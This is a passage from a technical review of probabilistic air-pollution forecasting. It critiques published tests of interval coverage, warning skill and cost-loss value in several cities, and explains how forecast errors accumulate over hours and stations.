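which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches the baseline and negative for anything worse. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier score the gain from gaming them becomes negligible over many forecasts.

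Persistence is the natural baseline for the next few hours, and it is easy to turn into a probabilistic forecast. Gneiting and colleagues did so for wind speed by adding the 19 most recent persistence errors to the latest reading, and the resulting 90% intervals covered 89.2% of measurements. Further ahead, climatology is usually harder to beat. It is the distribution of past measurements for the same season and, for hourly data, the same time of day. In Beijing, persistence a day ahead did worse than a constant forecast of the test period's average would have. The 17.6% improvement over persistence falls to about 13% against that average. A probabilistic model's advantage over a point forecast should also hold when the point forecast is given a fixed range taken from its past errors. Otherwise, the advantage may reflect only uncertainty that a simple calculation could have supplied.

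### Too few severe days

None of these measures can make up for a shortage of severe episodes. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance each day that PM2.5 will pass a very high limit, and the limit is passed on 7 of 730 test days. That matches the forecast, but it would also be unsurprising if the true chance were 0.4% or 2%. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 would take precautions at 2% but not at 0.4%. The real uncertainty is even greater, because the seven days may belong to only two episodes.

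Checking intervals on severe days is no easier. If a model's 90% intervals actually cover only 70% of the days forecast to be severe, there is still about a one-in-four chance that they miss at most one of eight such test days, which would look consistent with the 90% label. Pooling stations adds fewer independent cases than it seems to, because one smoke plume can cover all of them. Pooling years mixes periods with different emissions and often different versions of the model. Researchers can lower the threshold for a severe day until there are enough cases, but calibration at 35 µg/m³ doesn't guarantee calibration at 150 µg/m³.

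## Tests on past measurements at single places

Researchers can test a probabilistic forecast with few resources by using past data. They train a model on some years of data, run it on a later period, and compare its intervals and warnings with the recorded values. Nobody acts on these forecasts, so the tests directly measure interval coverage, interval width and missed episodes. The tests can help evaluate decisions only if researchers also include the costs.

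### Intervals in Trondheim and Madrid

In 2021, Murad and colleagues compared most of the methods described earlier on the same data. They trained each model on 2019 and tested it on January 2020, forecasting PM2.5 and PM10 for the next 24 hours at four stations in Trondheim. This gives eight series of 744 hours each. The middle columns below are for PM10 at the Elgeseter station, and the last column gives the range over every series with a published figure.

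| Method | Coverage, Elgeseter PM10 | Mean width (µg/m³) | Coverage over all series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 69% | 12.5 | 57–77% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69% | 12.1 | 55–72% |
| Quantile regression | 72% | 14.8 | 61–72% (two series) |
| SWAG | 76% | 16.6 | 71–82% |
| Bayesian network | 90% | 25.1 | 90–99% |
| Gaussian process | 92% | 37.0 | one series only |

These figures should be compared with each method's nominal level, which isn't the same for all of them. The quantile regression intervals ran from the 5% to the 95% quantile, so they should have covered 90%. For the neural networks, Murad and colleagues give the example of a 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean. If they used that level throughout, even the Bayesian network fell short at Elgeseter, and the deep ensemble missed 31% of hours instead of 5%.

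A shortfall of that size can lead to missed warnings. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 95% interval that covers only 69% of outcomes has a standard deviation about half as large as it should be. When the limit lies one true standard deviation above the forecast, the real chance of exceeding it is 16%, but the overconfident model gives about 3%. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 should act when the chance is above 10%, so relying on this model would lead them not to act when they should.

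The methods with better coverage had much wider intervals. At Elgeseter, the Bayesian network's intervals were twice as wide as the ensemble's, and the Gaussian process's were three times as wide. A typical Bayesian interval was as wide as the whole "Very low" band for PM10 in the European index used in the study, which runs from 0 to 25 µg/m³. At another station, Bakke Kirke, the Bayesian network's PM2.5 intervals contained the measured value in 99% of hours, which suggests they were wider than necessary.

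CRPS, which rewards both calibration and sharpness, ranks the models differently from coverage. At Elgeseter the Bayesian network scored best, at 0.47. The Gaussian process had good coverage but very wide intervals, and its score of 0.53 was slightly worse than the 0.52 of the overconfident deep ensemble, which had narrow intervals and poor coverage. The scores are too small to be in µg/m³ and appear to be based on rescaled data.

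The test covered only one month, and pollution levels are similar from one hour to the next, so its 744 hours provide perhaps a few weeks' worth of independent evidence. That is enough to distinguish 69% from 95%, but not 90% from 92%. The training year also included only one January, so the models had seen just one winter month like the test month.

Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte used a much longer record in their 2021 comparison in Madrid, with hourly nitrogen dioxide from 2013 to 2019, though from one station. They wanted to support decisions on traffic restrictions. Because these restrictions are unpopular, a city needs to know how likely a breach is before imposing them. Each test forecast started at 10 a.m., when the data arrive in the working system, and covered up to 60 hours ahead. The models used 102 inputs, including past nitrogen dioxide and ozone, the calendar and a regional pollution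 forecast on a 10 km grid.

Boosted trees trained to predict quantiles had the best average CRPS of the ten models, 8.0 µg/m³. A nearest-neighbour model applied to the errors of a linear regression scored 9.3, and a quantile forest scored 11.9. The boosted trees' distributions were too narrow, and the forest's were too wide. The nearest-neighbour model and another boosting method, NGBoost, seemed to do better at the 90% quantile, which is closer to what a traffic restriction depends on.

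Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte did not consider the narrow distributions a critical problem because users mainly care about the upper tail, but narrowness does the most damage there. In the earlier example of an hour with a median of 80 µg/m³, the chance of exceeding 180 µg/m³ was about 2%. If the model understated the standard deviation of the logarithm as 0.3 instead of 0.4, it would put the chance at about 0.35%, about a sixth of the true figure. The study compares forecast distributions but does not count how often they would have correctly warned of hours above 180 µg/m³, so it does not test the traffic decision itself.

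### Coverage by severity in Bangladesh

Islam and colleagues made interval forecasts of the next day's highest air-quality index in Bangladeshi cities. They trained on data from August 2022 to the end of 2023, set the interval margins on data from 2024, and tested on data from 1 January to 23 November 2025. The data set had 103 city labels but only 61 distinct series, because the values were identical within each of 28 groups of two to four cities. They gave each city in these groups a smaller weight so that copies did not count as extra evidence. They call the records city-referenced estimates because nothing in the data set confirms that each came from a physical monitor.

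They built 90% conformal intervals in three ways:

| Interval | Coverage | Mean width (index points) | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same margin every day | 88.6% | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| Separate margins for four forecast ranges | 88.7% | 42.2 | 42.1 |
| Separate margins, widened for high-risk forecasts | 92.1% | 52.3 | 42.1 |

Separate margins made the intervals 8% narrower with no loss of coverage. The widening in the last row was designed to catch at least 95% of days with an index of 201 or more, and it caught 97.2% of them in 2025. It raised the average width by 24% but left the median unchanged, so all the extra width fell on a minority of days. It flagged 27.5% of all days, so a city that took emergency measures on every flagged day would do so about 100 days a year. The flag therefore suits minor precautions better than closing schools.

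Coverage was lowest, at 86.8%, on days in the category "Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups". Islam and colleagues grouped the days by the category that actually occurred. As explained earlier, this can make coverage look uneven even for a perfect forecast.

### Intervals months ahead in Delhi and Mumbai

In their Indian tests, Jahan and colleagues forecast much further ahead, at 30, 60 and 90 days. Their model, GraphSVR, combines each station's last 24 days of readings with information from nearby stations. To forecast later days, it uses its own earlier forecasts as input. For Delhi they trained it on data from 2019–2022 and tested it on 2023, and for Mumbai they trained it on 2021–2023 and tested it on 2024.

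The researchers published no coverage rates or nominal level for their conformal intervals, and the only evidence that the intervals are calibrated is a set of plots for two stations in each city. By their formula, the interval for any day uses errors up to the day before. In a 90-day forecast issued on 1 April, the interval for 20 June would therefore depend on errors from as late as 19 June, which are unknown in April. If the researchers applied the formula literally, the plotted intervals adapt to volatile periods partly because they use measurements from those periods. A planner in April would have to rely on errors from earlier forecasts, so the intervals could not widen in response to a dust storm in May.

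### Hours above the limit in Trondheim

Coverage is measured over all hours, but the municipality of Trondheim wanted to know when particle levels would exceed a limit. Murad and colleagues trained separate models to forecast the probability that levels would rise above the "Very low" band, which ends at 15 µg/m³ for PM2.5 and 25 µg/m³ for PM10. They chose this low threshold because levels in the city rarely rise above the next band.

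They then turned the probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts and measured recall, the share of actual exceedances that were forecast, and precision, the share of forecast exceedances that happened. At three of the stations, recall ranged from 19% to 64% depending on the method and pollutant. At the fourth, E6-Tiller, no method predicted more than 12% of the PM10 exceedances and none predicted any for PM2.5, probably because there were very few exceedances.

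The PM2.5 forecasts for E6-Tiller nevertheless had the best Brier scores in the study, between 0.01 and 0.02. When exceedances are rare, a model that always gives a probability near zero gets a low Brier score, about equal to the share of hours that exceeded the limit, even if it is useless for warnings.

Low recall can come from the probability threshold for a warning as well as from the model. For PM2.5 at Bakke Kirke, the Bayesian network had a precision of 100% and a recall of 44%. All its warnings were correct, so with a lower threshold it might have caught more exceedances but also raised some false alarms. SWAG had a precision of 66% and a recall of 64% there.

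Whether the Bayesian network or SWAG gives better warnings depends on the user's cost-loss ratio. When this ratio is higher than the share of hours that exceed the limit, the relative economic value defined earlier can be calculated from precision and recall. At a ratio of 0.2, the Bayesian network's warnings have a value of 0.44 and SWAG's 0.56. At 0.5, the Bayesian network's value is still 0.44, but SWAG's is 0.31. The two are equal at a ratio of about 0.38. Murad and colleagues found the Bayesian network best on Brier score and cross-entropy, another measure of probabilities, but a user whose loss from a missed episode is large compared with the cost of acting on a warning would have been better off with SWAG's warnings as issued.

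### A second threshold for confidence

Murad and colleagues also tested a rule for deciding when to take measures in advance. The Norwegian government had proposed stricter limits on dust, with penalties for municipalities that broke them, so Trondheim needed to make such decisions. Under the rule, the city acts only if the probability of an exceedance and the model's confidence in that probability are both above their thresholds. The confidence depends on how closely the forecasts from the Bayesian network's 1,000 samples agree.

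They compared this with an ordinary network that had the same structure and training but only the probability threshold. They scored both by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = hits / (hits + ½ × (false alarms + misses))

The Bayesian network scored better over a wider range of thresholds, and Murad and colleagues concluded that probabilistic models are more suitable for risk-aware decisions. They left out the costs of the measures and of high pollution because these depend on the context. But scoring with F1 implies that a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, while a city facing a fine may consider a miss far worse than an unnecessary night of street cleaning.

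The ordinary network in this comparison also forecast a probability, so the test measures only the benefit of adding a second kind of uncertainty, not the benefit of forecasting a probability instead of a single value. Two thresholds also give the city more combinations to try than one, and a wide range of good combinations is useful only if the city can find one before winter begins.

The confidence threshold is also hard to reconcile with the cost-loss rule. Suppose that on one night all the sampled networks give a 30% chance of an exceedance, and on another night half give 10% and half give 50%. The average is 30% on both nights. If that average is calibrated, the city's expected loss is the same, and with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 it should clean the streets both times. A confidence threshold could cancel the cleaning on the second night because the networks disagree. The threshold would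 help only if the averaged probabilities tended to be too high on such nights. Past forecasts could reveal that bias, and recalibration could fix it.

### Warnings in Bangladesh

Islam and colleagues compared warnings from a point forecast with warnings from a separate probability model. They counted a day as unhealthy if its air-quality index was 151 or more, the start of the "Unhealthy" category. The point forecast, which gave a warning when it reached 151, caught 80.5% of unhealthy days (recall), and 97.9% of its warnings were correct (precision). The probability model had higher recall, at 87.6%, but lower precision, at 94.3%.

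The published precision, recall and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of other days left unwarned) together imply that about 38% of the test days were unhealthy. That makes it possible to convert the results into counts per 1,000 days and into economic value:

| Warning method | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Value at ratio 0.2 | Value at ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
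| Point forecast of 151 or more | 303 | 74 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Persistence (today's index is 151 or more) | 327 | 50 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression | 328 | 49 | 23 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Probability model | 330 | 47 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

For every 1,000 days, the probability model correctly predicted 27 more unhealthy days than the point forecast and raised 13 more false alarms. The extra warnings are worthwhile for anyone with a cost-loss ratio below about two-thirds.

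However, the comparison favored the probability model. Islam and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 on the 2024 data, kept the one with the best F1, 0.475, and applied it to 2025. They left the point forecast's cut-off at 151 without tuning it. They trained the point forecast on absolute error, so it estimates the median, and a median of 151 means an even chance of an unhealthy day. A cut-off of 151 is therefore roughly right for a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 and too high for anyone with a lower ratio.

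The values in the table fit this explanation. The probability model leads the point forecast by only 0.03 at a ratio of 0.5, and by 0.15 at 0.2. Warning whenever the point forecast reached, say, 140 might have closed much of the gap. Islam and colleagues did not test this, so their results cannot separate the benefit of forecasting a probability from that of choosing a better cut-off. Logistic regression, a much simpler probability model with its own tuned cut-off, came close to the main model on every measure, which also suggests that a good part of the main model's advantage over the point forecast came from the cut-off.

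The model's output is somewhat higher than the real chance of an unhealthy day because Islam and colleagues gave the rarer class of days extra weight in training, so that healthy and unhealthy days counted equally. If 38% of the training days were unhealthy, as in the test period, an output of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 38%, and the tuned cut-off of 0.475 to about 35%. A school with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 that acted on an output of 20% would be acting when the real chance was about 13%. Recalibrating the output on the 2024 data would correct this.

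Persistence, which assumes that tomorrow will be like today, needs no model. It correctly predicted 86.8% of unhealthy days, more than the point forecast did. Users with cost-loss ratios below about 0.35 would have done better with persistence than with the point forecast. Unhealthy days in Bangladesh come in long runs, and persistence misses only the first day of each run. A miss rate of 13.2% means that the runs lasted about 7.6 days on average.

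A warning is most useful on the first day of a run of polluted days, since by the third day people can see the haze, but persistence never predicts that first day. A model could match persistence on recall by predicting many first days and missing some later ones, or by making almost the same forecasts as persistence, and the published figures don't distinguish the two. The models weren't given weather forecasts, which limits how well they can predict a change. Islam and colleagues suggest adding weather and emissions data to help predict sudden episodes.

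### How the test flatters the model

In the Bangladesh study, Islam and colleagues measured how much a careless test can distort results. When they split the data by date, the average error of the point forecast was 9.76 index points, compared with 13.39 for persistence. When they instead assigned days to training and test sets at random, the error fell to 6.15, which would have doubled the apparent improvement over persistence from 27% to 54%.

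A random split would also make intervals too narrow. Margins based on errors that are 37% too small would be about 37% too narrow. If the errors are normally distributed, intervals labelled 90% would then cover about 70% of days once the model was in use.

Weak competitors can also make a model look better than it is. Jahan and colleagues compared GraphSVR with nine other models, reusing published results for the Delhi comparisons. For PM10 in Delhi from April to June, 90 days ahead, GraphSVR had a CRPS of 45 µg/m³, half the 90 of ARIMA, a classical time-series model. But the CRPS of a point forecast equals its absolute error, and ARIMA's average absolute error was 69, so ARIMA would have scored better with its point forecast alone. GraphSVR improves on that point forecast by 35%.

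The nine models did not include climatology, which is usually the harder baseline to beat that far ahead. The gains were also less consistent in Mumbai, where GraphSVR's average error for PM2.5 from October to December was 18.50 µg/m³ and ARIMA's was 18.46.

Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte ranked their ten Madrid models with a statistical test that treated the 60 lead times as separate data sets, and found practically no chance of such differences arising by luck. But forecasts for 30 and 31 hours ahead share nearly all their data, so the test had far fewer than 60 independent results. The researchers also used five-fold cross-validation, which usually trains a model on data from after the test period as well as before it, whereas a working service has only past data.

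### Places without monitors

A forecast for a monitored station can use that station's latest readings. Most people live some distance from a monitor, where a model has to estimate air quality from satellites, weather and other stations. Islam and colleagues held out groups of cities and found that the error rose only from 9.76 to 10.66 index points in the hardest case, but the model could still use each held-out city's recent index.

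Adjei and colleagues ran a stricter test with about two million PM2.5 records, collected from 2017 to 2022 at 404 sites in 29 African countries. They estimated PM2.5 at sites left out of the model's training data, which is a different task from forecasting the next day's level. The model explained only 13% of the variation at these sites. Its RMSE was 30.8 µg/m³, 7% lower than the 33.2 µg/m³ from a baseline of monthly averages. Earlier studies that covered smaller regions and split their data at random had reported models that explained more than 90% of the variation.

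Coverage of the nominal 90% intervals was 65.3% in East Africa, as described earlier, 82.1% in Central Africa (31 sites) and 83.7% overall. In West Africa the intervals reached their target coverage but, at 41.5 µg/m³ on average, were too wide to be of much use for deciding whether a particular town has an air-quality problem. An estimate of 40 µg/m³ there has a range of about 19 to 61 µg/m³, which runs from "Moderate" to "Unhealthy" on the US index. The model also classified every "Hazardous" reading as "Unhealthy", two categories too low.

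Based on these results, Adjei and colleagues propose rating regions as high, medium, low or unreliable, and withholding climate finance from unreliable regions until more monitors are installed. The ratings depend on how much variation the model explains and how wide its intervals are, but not on coverage, which revealed the failure in East Africa. With the published numbers for East Africa as a whole, the formula gives a rating of "low" rather than "unreliable". Because the formula rewards narrow intervals, a region whose intervals are too narrow can get a better rating than it deserves.

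*Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening* (2026) explains one way such failures arise. Its simulated example has 100 monitors in two distant clusters and a target site inside one of them. If the errors used to set the margin all come from the other cluster, they resemble each other and give almost no information about the target, so the intervals contain the true value less often than they should. The paper proposes predicting each error from the errors at other monitors, using a model of how similarity fades with distance, and building the interval from the part of the error that this prediction misses.

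In simulations with randomly placed monitors, the method gave intervals 14% to 48% narrower than ordinary conformal ones, with coverage still close to 90%. For PM2.5 across the United States, it also produced narrower intervals within the monitoring network and identified regions at risk of poor coverage. The coverage guarantee depends on the assumed model of similarity being right, which ordinary conformal prediction does not require.

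The check for regions at risk compares the size of errors at held-out monitors in a region with the margin used in the intervals. Neither this check nor a test like the African one is possible in a country with no monitors, so the width of the interval there depends on the assumption that errors behave as they do elsewhere.

### Adding costs to a past record

Past records are enough to estimate what a forecast would have been worth to many different users. As the Bangladesh figures show, the estimate needs only the number of hits, misses and false alarms and a range of cost-loss ratios. None of these studies published such an estimate, although nearly all cite decisions by authorities as a reason for the work. A fair estimate would also apply the best warning level for each user to the point forecast, with that level chosen on earlier data. In the idealised school example, the best fixed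 level recovered about 70% of the avoidable expense, and no study here measures how much more probabilities could recover in a real city.

Results for common events may not hold for rare ones. Air in Bangladesh was unhealthy on 38% of days, which gives thousands of cases for choosing a cut-off. Trondheim's threshold is so low that exceeding it would not trigger an alert in most cities, and the forecasts there still missed many exceedances. At higher limits, a one-year test often has too few events to tune a cut-off.

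Past measurements may reflect the effects of earlier warnings. Delhi restricts traffic and construction when pollution is high or likely to become so. If a forecast of 410 leads to restrictions and the index then reaches only 380, the forecast counts as a false alarm, although the restrictions may have lowered the index. A model trained on such data reflects pollution levels after officials have intervened, so its probability of a severe day is too low for an official deciding whether to intervene. Correcting for this requires an estimate of how much the restrictions reduced pollution, and comparing forecasts with measurements cannot provide one.

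## How uncertainty builds up over hours, days and places

Most of the tests described so far checked intervals for a single hour or day at one place, but many decisions depend on a longer period or a wider area. Daily limits for PM2.5 apply to the mean of 24 hourly values, and a city may restrict traffic when any of its monitors passes a threshold. To give the probability of such an event, a forecaster needs to know how errors grow with lead time and how closely errors at different hours and places are related.

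### How errors grow with lead time

Suppose that hourly PM2.5 at a station tends to drift back towards its usual level. Each hour it keeps 90% of its deviation from that level and also changes at random, with a standard deviation of 3 µg/m³. A forecaster who knows these rules starts from the latest reading and works forward an hour at a time. The error h hours ahead is then

eₕ = φ × eₕ₋₁ + εₕ

where φ = 0.9 is the persistence of errors from one hour to the next, and εₕ is the new error, with a standard deviation σ of 3. The new errors are independent, so their variances add up:

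variance of eₕ = σ² × (1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2h−2)) = σ² × (1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²)

| Hours ahead | Standard deviation of the error (µg/m³) | If errors simply accumulated (φ = 1) | Coverage of a 90% interval that never widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 90% |
| 3 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 71% |
| 6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 60% |
| 12 | 6.6 | 10.4 | 55% |
| 24 | 6.9 | 14.7 | 53% |

An interval that keeps its one-hour width covers barely half of the measurements a day ahead, and one that assumes errors simply accumulate would be more than twice as wide as necessary.

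The growth stops because old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive. The limit of 6.9 is also the ordinary scatter of PM2.5 around its usual level at this station. After 24 hours only 8% of the starting deviation remains (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08), so the forecast is hardly better than climatology.

Errors in real forecasts level off in a similar way. *MVAR* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) forecasts six pollutants in 75 cities of North China up to five days ahead, using a neural network trained on data from 2018–2022 and tested on 2023. Without weather data, the network's RMSE for PM2.5 was 29.7 µg/m³ on the first day, 33.9 on the second, 34.3 on the third and 34.1 on the fifth.

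A systematic error grows faster than a random one because it has the same sign at every step. If the model in the example ran 0.5 µg/m³ low at every step, the shortfall would reach 4.6 µg/m³ after 24 hours, about nine times the error of a single step. The random error only slightly more than doubles over the same period.

### Recursive and direct forecasts

A recursive model makes a short forecast and uses it as the starting point for the next one. AIFS-COMPO, for example, forecasts three hours at a time, so a five-day forecast takes 40 steps. A direct model has a separate output, or a separate network, for each lead time, so it predicts hour 24 from the latest readings in one step.

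If the model is right, the two approaches are equally accurate. In the example above, a direct model would learn that 8% of the deviation remains after 24 hours. Keeping 90% at each of 24 hourly steps also leaves 8%, and both approaches would have an error of 6.9.

Recursive and direct approaches differ when the model is slightly wrong. Suppose a recursive model has learned a persistence of 0.95 instead of 0.9, and the latest reading is 40 µg/m³ above the usual level. Its forecast for the next hour is 38 above that level instead of 36, a mistake smaller than the random error. After 24 steps, its forecast is still 11.7 above the usual level instead of 3.2. A direct model skips the intermediate steps, so this mistake can't compound. But it has to learn a much weaker relation from the same amount of data, and it forecasts each hour separately.

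Fan and colleagues combined the two approaches in an hourly version of MVAR. They trained separate networks to predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, and reached each lead time by repeatedly taking the longest step that fitted. Hour 23 takes six runs (three of 6 hours, one of 3 and two of 1), while hour 24 takes only one. RMSE follows a sawtooth pattern as lead time increases, and for PM2.5 it drops noticeably between hours 23 and 24. Most of this drop probably comes from taking fewer steps. Hour 24 also falls at the same time of day as the starting reading, but this is a small advantage because hour 23 is almost as close. For this system, a smooth formula for interval width would give intervals that are too narrow at hour 23 and too wide at hour 24.

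Training a network over several steps also limits compounding, because the network learns from inputs that contain its own errors. Later steps have larger errors, though, and can dominate the training. Fan and colleagues trained the main version of MVAR over eight six-hour steps and gave the first step 50 times the weight of the last. It did better on the first day than a version trained over 20 steps, and about as well on later days.

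### Feeding back the mean or a sample

A recursive model can output a distribution at every step, but if it feeds back only the mean, it uses its own forecast as if it were a measurement. At hour 24 its standard deviation is still the one-hour value of 3, so its 90% interval covers only 53% of measurements, as in the last row of the table.

To carry the uncertainty forward, the forecaster draws a random value from the distribution for the first hour, uses it to forecast the distribution for the second hour, draws again, and continues to hour 24. Repeating this 1,000 times gives 1,000 trajectories, or possible paths of pollution through the day. Their values at hour 24 have a standard deviation of about 6.9, which is correct.

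Feeding back the mean can also shift the forecast itself. Suppose haze above 50 µg/m³ reinforces itself and leads to 70 the next day, while anything lower clears to 20. Tomorrow's forecast is a 40% chance of 60 and a 60% chance of 30, with a mean of 42. If the model feeds back 42, it forecasts 20 for the day after. Sampled trajectories instead give a 40% chance of 70 and a 60% chance of 20.

Trajectories contain only the uncertainty that the forecaster puts into them. A network's faults persist from step to step, so a forecaster who uses a deep ensemble should use the same network throughout each trajectory. Suppose the networks' hourly forecasts differ by a standard deviation of 1 µg/m³. After 24 hours, the disagreement grows to 9.2 µg/m³ if each trajectory keeps its network, but only to 2.3 µg/m³ if the forecaster picks a new network every hour, because most of the differences cancel out.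 Monte Carlo dropout has the same problem if it switches off different units at each step.

FuXi-Air, the model of Geng and colleagues, forecasts 72 hours ahead in 12 steps of six hours, and a second network fills in the hours between. They plot 80% intervals, bounded by the forecast 10% and 90% quantiles, at 24, 48 and 72 hours, but do not specify which value the model feeds back at each step. If it feeds back only a central value, the interval at 72 hours reflects little more than the uncertainty of the last six hours. They also give no coverage rates, although the test year contained 709 forecasts per city, enough to check coverage at every lead time.

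### Uncertain weather

Most of these models also need weather forecasts, which have their own errors. The total variance of a pollution forecast is the variance that would remain if the weather were known, plus the variance caused by not knowing it. Suppose a model has a typical error of 8 µg/m³ when given the true wind, and each 1 m/s of wind error changes its forecast by 4 µg/m³. With a typical wind error of 1.5 m/s, the total error is √(8² + 6²) = 10 µg/m³, and with a wind error of 3 m/s, it is √(8² + 12²) ≈ 14.4 µg/m³.

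Geng and colleagues measured this effect in Shanghai by comparing forecasts based on predicted weather with forecasts based on ERA5, a reconstruction made afterwards from observations. On the first day, the RMSE for PM2.5 was 15.1 µg/m³ with predicted weather and 14.2 with ERA5. On the third day, it was 19.1 and 16.2. If the weather-related errors are independent of the others, they account for about 12% of the squared error on the first day and 28% on the third. Geng and colleagues describe the differences as small because all are below 3 µg/m³. However, 90% intervals based on the ERA5 errors would cover only about 84% of outcomes on the third day if used with predicted weather.

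The effect almost disappeared in North China. MVAR's fifth-day RMSE for PM2.5 was 31.4 µg/m³ with predicted weather and 31.3 with ERA5, although weather forecasts that far ahead have sizeable errors. One possible reason is that Fan and colleagues forecast the highest reading in each city, which may depend more on local sources than on the regional wind.

Forecasters can allow for weather errors in two ways. They can train or calibrate the pollution model on old weather forecasts for each lead time, so that the intervals include typical weather errors. Or they can run the pollution model once for each member of a weather ensemble, which also identifies the days when the weather is unusually hard to predict. Kheder and colleagues took the first approach with Foehn, but it didn't help much. On 2021 data, a version trained on ERA5 instead had a 1% lower CRPS over the seven lead times, though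 its CRPS was 0.6% higher one day ahead.

### Coverage at each lead time

Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, checked coverage by lead time for daily nitrogen dioxide at a station in Pasadena, California. They used three time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained on many kinds of data and applied to a new series without further training. Each model read 256 days of measurements and forecast the next 16. The nominal coverage was 80% because the models output only the quantiles from 10% to 90%, in steps of 10 points.

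Average coverage was close to nominal. Chronos's prediction intervals covered 79.8% of observations at one to four days ahead, 82.2% at five to eight and 83.3% at nine to 16, while the typical interval widened by about a fifth. The other two models' intervals covered 78.5% and 75.9% at one to four days.

Coverage over shorter periods was much less steady. Cho and Matteson calculated it over every run of 100 forecasts and measured how far it typically strayed from 80%. Chronos's coverage strayed by 8 percentage points at one to four days ahead and nearly 10 at nine to 16. Independent forecasts with perfect 80% intervals would stray by about 4 points by chance, so Chronos's intervals were too wide in some periods and too narrow in others.

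Cho and Matteson's remedy uses GARCH, a method from finance in which a large error today raises the expected size of tomorrow's error. It reduced Chronos's typical deviation from 8 points to 6.4 at one to four days, but made no difference at nine to 16 days, because GARCH forecasts of error size soon return to the long-run average. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its miss rate after every measurement, averaged 79.5% coverage at one to four days but strayed by nearly 16 points. It responds only to whether a measurement fell outside the interval, not how far outside. These results come from one station, and Cho and Matteson set the adaptive method's learning rate by convention, though they found no setting that consistently came close to their own method.

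An ensemble can also have no spread in some places. The model of Abeysinghe and colleagues generates random scenarios only at grid points where the first forecast exceeds the usual local level by a set margin. Elsewhere it keeps the first forecast to save computing, so all the scenarios are identical and the ensemble gives a 0% chance of any dust or smoke that the first forecast missed. People with a low cost-loss ratio need to know about even small risks of this kind.

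### From hours to a day and from stations to a city

Even if each hourly 90% interval is correct, the chance that all 24 in a day contain their measurements can be far below 90%. If hourly errors are independent, it is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. If the errors are related, it is higher, up to 90% when all the hours hit or miss together. The hourly intervals are the same in both cases, so a user can't work out the chance for the whole day from them alone.

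The relation between errors matters just as much for averages. Suppose each hourly forecast has an error of 6 µg/m³. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the daily mean has an error of 6/√24 ≈ 1.2. If every pair of hours has a correlation ρ of 0.8,

error of the mean = 6 × √(1/24 + (23/24) × 0.8) ≈ 5.4

If the forecast daily mean is 30 µg/m³ and the limit is 35, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 0.002% with independent errors and 18% with correlated errors. In the example with a persistence of 0.9, the daily mean has an error of 4.3, but treating the hourly errors as independent would give 1.3.

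Dependence between forecast errors at different places can raise or lower the risk. Suppose ten stations each have a 10% chance of passing a limit tomorrow. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they would all pass it together, under a single smoke plume, or not at all, the chance is 10%. The expected number of stations above the limit is one in both cases. A city that restricts traffic when any station exceeds the limit, and has a cost-loss ratio of 0.3, should restrict it in the first case but not in the second.

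### Restoring the links between hours and places

Many calibration methods work on one hour or station at a time, so they lose the links between hours and between stations. Forecasters can restore these links by rearranging the calibrated values to follow the order of another dataset.

Ensemble copula coupling takes the template from the original ensemble. Suppose three members forecast these values for two successive hours, and calibration then gives a corrected set of three values for each hour:

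| Member | Original forecast, hours 1 and 2 | After coupling, hours 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 25 | 22, 24 |
| B | 30, 40 | 44, 59 |
| C | 25, 28 | 31, 38 |

The corrected values are 22, 31 and 44 for the first hour and 24, 38 and 59 for the second. Member B was highest in both hours, so it gets the highest corrected value in both. Each hour keeps its calibrated distribution, and each member is again a plausible path. The method assumes that the original ensemble had the right pattern of dependence, even if its spread was wrong.

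The Schaake shuffle takes the template from past measurements instead, so it also works when there is only one original forecast. To build 20 members, the forecaster picks 20 past days, ranks their measurements at each hour and station, and gives the calibrated values the same order. If pollution at two stations usually rose together on those days, it also does in the new ensemble. The links between hours and stations reflect the chosen days rather than tomorrow's weather, so a template of windy days would give different links from a template of stagnant ones.

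### Checking whole paths

CRPS can't reveal whether the links are right, because it scores each hour separately and shuffling the members changes nothing within an hour. The energy score extends CRPS to a whole path:

energy score = average of ‖xᵢ − y‖ − ½ × average of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are members, y is the measured path, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance across all hours and stations together. The score is proper, but errors in the forecast's correlations change it only slightly.

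The variogram score is more sensitive to them. For every pair of hours or stations a and b, it compares the measured difference with the average difference among the members:

variogram score = sum over pairs of ( |yₐ − y_b|ᵖ − average of |xₐ − x_b|ᵖ )²

Forecasters often set the exponent p in the variogram score to 0.5, but p = 1 makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose PM2.5 is 40 µg/m³ in one hour and 42 in the next, and the forecasts for both hours have the same mean and a standard deviation of 6. If the hours are independent in the ensemble, the two values within a member differ by 6.8 on average, and the score is (6.8 − 2)², or about 23. If the hours have a correlation of 0.95, the values differ by 1.5 on average and the score is about 0.2. A forecast that is 20 µg/m³ too high at every hour gets the same score as one without that bias, because the differences between hours are the same,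 so forecasters need to use the variogram score with CRPS or the energy score.

A user who wants one range for the whole day needs a band that contains all 24 measurements with 90% probability. The simplest method makes each hourly interval a 99.6% interval, which keeps the chance of missing any measurement to at most 10%, however the errors are related. If the errors follow a bell curve, these intervals are 74% wider than ordinary 90% intervals. Conformal prediction needs at least 239 calibration days to produce them.

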